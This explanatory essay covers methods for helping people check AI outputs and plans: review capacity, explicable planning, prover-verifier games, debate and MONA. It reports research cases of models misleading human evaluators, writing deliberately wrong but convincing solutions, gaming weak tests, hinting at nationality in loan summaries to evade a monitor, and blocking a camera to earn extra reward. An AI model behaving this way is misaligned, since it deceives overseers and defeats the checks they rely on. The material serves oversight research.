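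This comparison covers far more cases than a handful of expected answers would, but it misses inputs that nobody tries and can't reveal a mistake that the new version has copied from the old one. Rust's compiler, the program that turns the code into something a computer can run, also rejects many errors in the use of memory, except in passages the programmer has marked as "unsafe". Reviewers can search for these passages, much as they search Lean code for "sorry".

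Reading everything is hardly an option. The time it takes depends on the reviewer's speed:

| Lines read per hour | Hours for 535,496 lines | Reviewers needed to finish in 11 eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,677 | 31 |
| 400 | 1,339 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 535 | 7 |

A single reviewer reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about eight months of working days. Few people can read code attentively for that long each day, so the review would actually take longer. At 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each line and would probably miss a lot.

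### Reviewing more changes in the same time

Most machine-written code arrives in smaller pieces. A developer submits a change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and the team either merges it into the program or rejects it. The team can revert a merged change that causes trouble. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose number of pull requests roughly doubled, while merge and revert rates stayed flat.

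When the number of changes doubles and the merge and revert rates stay flat, the numbers of merged changes and reverts also double. The people who deal with the faults then have twice as much work, even if the code and the reviews are as good as before.

Flat rates can also hide a decline in reviewing. Suppose reviewers send faulty changes back for repair and merge them afterwards, so that catching a fault doesn't affect the merge rate:

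| | Faulty changes per 100 submitted | Share that reviewers catch | Faults merged per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| After | 6 | 50% | 3 |

If teams revert the same share of merged faults, both rows have the same revert rate. In the second row, the code is better but reviewers catch a smaller share of its faults. The weaker review is harmless until the code gets worse again, for example because developers start using the tool on harder problems.

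Reverts are an incomplete measure anyway, because a team may fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the first one, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Teams can measure their reviewers more directly by planting known faults in a sample of changes, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing any they miss before release. With 100 planted faults, the measured share found is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

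### Judging answers against the clock

Experiments on human evaluators use the same idea, with answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after the model was trained on human approval. They approved wrong outputs from the trained model more often, by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs, although the model had not become better at the tasks.

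These results come from older models, but they show how much less reliable a hurried approval can be. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An approved answer then has a 69% chance of being right. If they approve 64% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 58%, hardly better than the 50% they would get by approving everything. The evaluators had minutes to decide, while pilots have seconds. More time alone might not have been enough, which is one reason researchers also try to train models to write answers that are easier to check.

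## Training and designing planners whose plans people can check

In most of the earlier cases, people had to check whatever plan the system gave them, but developers can also change the system so that its plans are easier to check. They can make a planner favour plans that people expect, or have it explain why it departs from them. They can train it to write arguments that a weaker checker can follow, or reward it only for steps whose value an overseer can see in advance. All of these methods can reduce performance somewhat. It is harder to tell whether they make people better at rejecting bad plans, because a bad plan is easier to approve when it looks sensible.

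### Paying for predictable plans

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, describe a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot can't move around easily, breaking the bulbs may have the lowest cost in its own model, but people in the room would be alarmed. The researchers therefore propose a planner that minimises

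cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the observer expects

where people choose the weight α. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, allows for several expected plans and measures the distance to the nearest one.

In the two-route example, with a loss counted as 1,000 minutes, the direct road comes to 20 and the detour to 16. If the observer expects the direct road, and the distance is the number of steps the observer would not expect, the direct road has a distance of 0 and the detour has a distance of 1, for the drive to the junction. Adding α times the distance gives totals of 20 and 16 + α, so the planner takes the detour only if α is below 4.

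Designers can limit how much they pay for predictability. If no plan has a distance above D, the chosen plan costs at most αD more than the cheapest one, because the cheapest plan's own total includes a charge of at most αD. With α = 3 in the example, the sacrifice can never exceed 3 minutes. But these minutes include the risk of a loss. With α = 5 the vehicle takes the direct road and accepts a 1% chance of loss instead of 0.2%, just to avoid surprising somebody. (Tuning ACAS X to give advice that pilots would accept involved a similar trade.)

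The planner also has to know what people expect, which they rarely write down. Zhang and colleagues asked people to label each action with the task it seemed to serve, or to leave it blank if they saw no purpose. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels and used the share of labelled actions as the plan's explicability score. In simulated tests, where simple rules stood in for the human labellers, the predictions were rather loose, with scores generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. The researchers say that plans were about 10% longer when the planner favoured predictable ones, but the step counts they list for six trials give an average increase of 6.5%, ranging from almost nothing to 12%.

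They also tested the method with a real robot that built towers from blocks. The blocks looked alike, but some were heavy and took more effort to lift, and only the robot could tell which. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems, one that took the least effort and one that was predictable. The problems were chosen because the least-effort plan was likely to look odd. The viewers saw a purpose in 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% of those in the predictable plans. For comprehensibility, they rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 and the predictable plans 9.65.

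In the researchers' example, the optimal plan made extra moves with light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one, which looks pointless to anyone who thinks all the blocks weigh the same. The predictable plan lifted the heavy block, so it was easier to understand but worse. A balloon planner built to be predictable would have tacked less often, since Loon's engineers expected straight paths.

The main objection is that a predictable plan can be wrong. The "do not climb" advisory that removed 500 feet of separation between two aircraft would have scored well for explicability because it looked cautious. None of the thirteen viewers had to find a faulty plan, so the experiment doesn't show that predictable plans are easier to check. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the measure in reverse, to produce plans that confuse an enemy.

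*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) also points out that a predictable plan may not exist. If the road the observer expects is closed, the vehicle can't take it whatever the value of α, and someone has to explain the detour.

### Explaining the difference between two models

A planner that explains a plan using only its own model may not convince someone who has a different one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, instead treat an explanation as a change to the observer's model that makes the plan optimal there too. The explanation aims to shrink this gap:

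gap = cost of the planner's plan − cost of the best plan, both calculated in the observer's model

The observer in the first section put the cost of the direct road at 11 and that of the detour at 16, so the gap is 5. The planner's explanation is "the chance of loss on the direct road is 1%, not 0.1%". With that figure, the detour becomes the best plan in the observer's model and the gap is zero. The observer doesn't need to hear about the junction, the value function or any other road.

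*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) requires every change an explanation makes to the observer's model to come from the planner's own model. This prevents invented facts, but the planner can still pass on its own mistakes. If the 1% comes from last winter's records and the bridge is now dry, the same explanation still leads the observer, who was right before, to agree with the planner.

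An overseer can reduce this danger by checking whether the explanation is true. They only have to find out whether there is ice on the bridge, not judge the whole route. One photograph or phone call is enough to show whether the planner had better information or a wrong model. The explanation should therefore include the source and date of the figure, even though the definition doesn't require either.

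The planner usually looks for the smallest change that is enough. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that there is often more than one smallest change and that people value formally equivalent changes differently. A short explanation can also leave out something the observer would care about. Suppose the detour passes a school at closing time and the objective doesn't account for this. The ice alone makes the detour optimal, so the explanation mentions only the ice and leaves out the school.

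People can check a plan more easily if they can ask the planner for alternatives. In *Contrastive Explanations*, the user adds a constraint, such as "take the direct road" or "avoid the school", and the planner solves the problem again. The user can then compare the two plans. If avoiding the school adds only half a minute, the user can require that route without working out why the original plan didn't avoid the school. This only works if the user thinks of the right question, and the new figures still come from the planner's model.

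*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, examined whether people naturally explain plans this way. In its first experiment, participants saw a map, a plan and a teammate's different map. They annotated 12 plans to show the teammate that each was correct and optimal. The experiment did not test whether such explanations help the person who receives them.

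### Whether explanations help people reject wrong plans

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to count approvals of right and wrong plans separately. Suppose 80 of 100 plans are right and 20 are wrong, and overseers get one of three kinds of help:

| Help | Right plans approved | Wrong plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 8 | 68 |
| Argument for the plan | 72 | 12 | 80 |
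| List of possible flaws | 52 | 3 | 69 |

These figures are invented, but they show how an average can mislead. People who see the argument for the plan make by far the most correct decisions, but they approve 50% more wrong plans than people with no help. If approving a wrong plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 104 with no help, 128 with the argument and 58 with the list of flaws.

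Experiments have shown a similar difference. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues described in the previous section, a model trained on human approval became better at getting wrong answers approved without becoming more accurate. By contrast, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they read critiques from a model trained to describe flaws. The models' different training may explain much of the difference in results, but the experiments also used different tasks, so they aren't a direct comparison.

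Neither experiment involved route planning. University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* comes closer. It describes a method for explaining the choices of optimisers, such as which packages a drone should carry within its weight limit. A learned model analyses the optimiser's solutions and generates a plain-language explanation of which constraints mattered, such as the battery limit. The university says this lets people challenge a decision before anyone acts on it. That is plausible, but its announcement describes no test of whether people with such explanations reject more bad decisions. The explanation also comes from a separate model, so it could misdescribe how the optimiser made its choice.

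### Training a strong model against a weak checker

A developer can try to train a model to make arguments that are convincing only when they are right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using primary-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a weak model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

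The researchers first trained the prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible while still reaching correct answers. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

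The alternative training repeats two stages. In the first, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the second, the prover receives an instruction to play one of two roles. The "helpful" role calls for a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" role for an incorrect one that the verifier accepts. In the most successful version, the reward for each solution was

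+ (score − average score), if the score is above average and the solution fits the role

− (score − average score), if the score is above average and the solution doesn't fit the role

− 1, if the score is not above average

Here the average is over a batch of solutions to the same problem. The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions in its next round, so the same trick rarely fools it again.

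The training is meant to produce two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whoever wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal outcome of the game has both properties. Their proof allows the prover to use any strategy, which no real model can do, so in practice they could only test whether the verifier became harder to fool. They found that it did, because new attackers generally needed more and more training to find a trick that worked.

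Training became unstable and the solutions turned to gibberish when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to follow. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly 16,000 judgements. The analysis leaves out four people whose results were no better than chance. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so approving everything would have scored only 50%. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds until it matched their accuracy on the original model's. The final model also solved far more problems than the original.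 This is some of the better evidence that training can improve people's checking and not just increase their trust, though overall accuracy could hide a shift between accepting incorrect solutions and rejecting correct ones.

The method improved clarity, but OpenAI says it achieved half the accuracy improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the method and 80% with training for correctness alone, which would mean the model started at around 40%.

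The same training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing but wrong solutions. One of these sneaky solutions works out how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400. It sets up the division correctly but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. A hurried reader could miss the error. In a pilot study, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the model's training went on. But the study had only ten participants, who judged solutions from each training round in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

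The most serious limitation is that the method requires knowing the right answer to every training problem, and nobody knows the safest route across Mars. Developers would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that the clear style, and the link between clarity and correctness, carried over to problems whose answers are unknown. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of easy problems and didn't test whether this happens.

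### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the loss in accuracy came from making one text do two jobs, since the model used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kim and Lee separated these jobs. Their solver trains only for correct answers, and a second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check. Using much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues, they report these accuracies on 1,024 maths problems:

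| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One prover doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. Kim and Lee mention that the single prover may also have done poorly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

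They didn't test the translations on people, and observed only that they generally became shorter and more structured. Testing on people matters because the translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total. A tidy rewrite helps people if it makes those errors easier to see, but if it makes them look credible, people are worse off than with a messy solution they would have distrusted.

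A translation can also reach the right answer by a different argument from the solver's, as happened with the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Such a translation wouldn't show how the solver works, so it is little help in predicting how the solver will behave on the next problem.

### Debate between two models

In the experiments above, the judge reads one side's argument. In a debate, a second model looks for mistakes in the first model's answer, and a person judges which model is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The first model writes the change, and the second claims that a function returns a wrong value for some input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation,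 and the second replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number and can ignore the rest of the change.

This works only if the honest side can find the flaw. A dishonest debater can break an argument into pieces so that one piece is false but neither side can tell which. Suppose it claims that a huge number has no factors. A fast test shows that the number does have factors but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false and has to pick one to challenge. If just one range contains a factor, a random pick is right 1 time in 10. If the dishonest debater splits the chosen range into ten again, and then once more, the chance of picking the right range all three times is 1 in 1,000.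 Obfuscated arguments like this also appeared in earlier debate experiments without anyone planning them.

The 2025 proposal changes what the second model has to do. The first model, the prover, still breaks its argument into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and state whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and at the end a person judges a claim small enough to check. In this last round

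prover's reward = direction × (human verdict − estimate)

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator receives the opposite amount.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being empty. If the prover picks a range at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. The prover can gain on average only if it can locate the factor better than the estimator can. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because the uncertainty counts against the side that made the argument.

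Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. They also prove that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. They define stability using a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

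Suppose two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has ρ = 10. A rover plan in which all 25 segments must be safe would have ρ = 25.

The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step one. The protocol therefore tends to reject long, delicate arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the safe side. The protocol could still rule out some good unexpected routes, since a route may depend on several forecasts all coming true.

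The guarantee of "comparable" computing power is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. A real estimator might need far less work than the bound allows. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in a way that didn't support the main result.

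Debate also doesn't address some problems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who are honest and keep to the task can still disclose information that people don't want revealed.

Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues summarise three. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained only to be persuasive could help human judges and weaker models reach the right answer.

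All three mainly used questions about a fictional story, and debaters could support their claims with quotations checked against the text. This resembles the case where a planner knows about ice on the bridge and the overseer doesn't, because one verified fact can settle the matter. It is less like AlphaGo's move 37, where both sides could see the whole board but people couldn't follow the consequences. Debate may therefore work better for revealing missing information than for explaining reasoning the judge can't follow.

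### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

The methods so far try to help people judge more of what a system can do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead try to keep the system to plans that people can already judge. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA takes the later rewards that an ordinary learning system counts and replaces them with an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be:

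ordinary training: maximise reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + overseer's approval

The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from what later turned out to score well. Suppose it has a choice between two steps, and approval is the only immediate reward:

| Step | Approval | Later rewards | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
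|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Y | 3 | 20 | 23 | 3 |

Ordinary training teaches the system to choose Y, whereas MONA teaches it to choose X. Y might earn the later 20 points because it leads to a better route than the overseer can foresee, or because it lets the system fool whatever awards those points. A system trained with MONA gives up Y in both cases, so nobody has to tell them apart.

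Whether that is a good trade depends on the possible harm. Suppose the 10 for X is genuine. If a fooled scorer would make Y worthless but harmless, Y is the better choice on average when it has more than a 43% chance of being genuine. If fooling the scorer would do damage worth 100, that chance has to be above 89%. Move 37 falls on the losing side of this trade. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because people were surprised by the foresight it involved. In Go the score can't be fooled, so giving up the move gains nothing. (A quantilizer also limits optimisation, but it relies on a baseline of plans and not on an overseer's opinion of each step.)

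The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training led to tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. MONA scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
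- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor didn't notice. Under MONA, changing the stated nationality had almost no effect on the decisions.
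- A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers wanted.

The loan experiment is the most relevant to overseers, because each summary looked acceptable on its own. In one example, the summary for an English applicant cast doubt on their finances, while the summary for a Welsh applicant presented identical figures more favourably. The researchers found the pattern by changing only the applicant's nationality and comparing the summaries.

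These are small, artificial settings, and the two with language models have only two steps each. The researchers built in something that a model could learn to exploit under ordinary training, so the results show that MONA can prevent this kind of cheating, but not how often it would otherwise occur. MONA also removes only the incentive to cheat that the training itself creates, so a model that had learned to cheat elsewhere could still do so.

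MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the expected test cases and returns the stored answers. A model can also earn approval for a step by misleading the overseer about it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with methods that improve the evaluation.

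Explanations could do this, and they would also reduce what MONA gives up. If the system explains step Y and the overseer's approval rises from 3 to 6, MONA will choose Y. A Loon engineer might have approved a zigzag after seeing the wind forecast. But if the explanation is false, the system has cheated in one step, and the researchers warn that letting a system argue for its actions makes this more likely. During training, the overseer can take longer to decide than a pilot or drone operator can when the system is in use. The researchers suggest approval could even come from prediction markets or whole research projects.

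Approval has to reflect whether a step seems good in advance, not how it turned out. When the researchers instead based approval in the loan task on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the hints about nationality came back.

That restriction complicates things for overseers who want to learn from experience. Loon's team came to trust zigzags only after letting a balloon finish one. Under MONA, a team could run such trials separately, work out why the manoeuvre succeeded, and approve it in future. If they approved whatever had scored well before, they would bring the later rewards back into training, along with any errors in the scoring.

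Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. They also warned that a capable system trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better, as the loan model did with its summaries.
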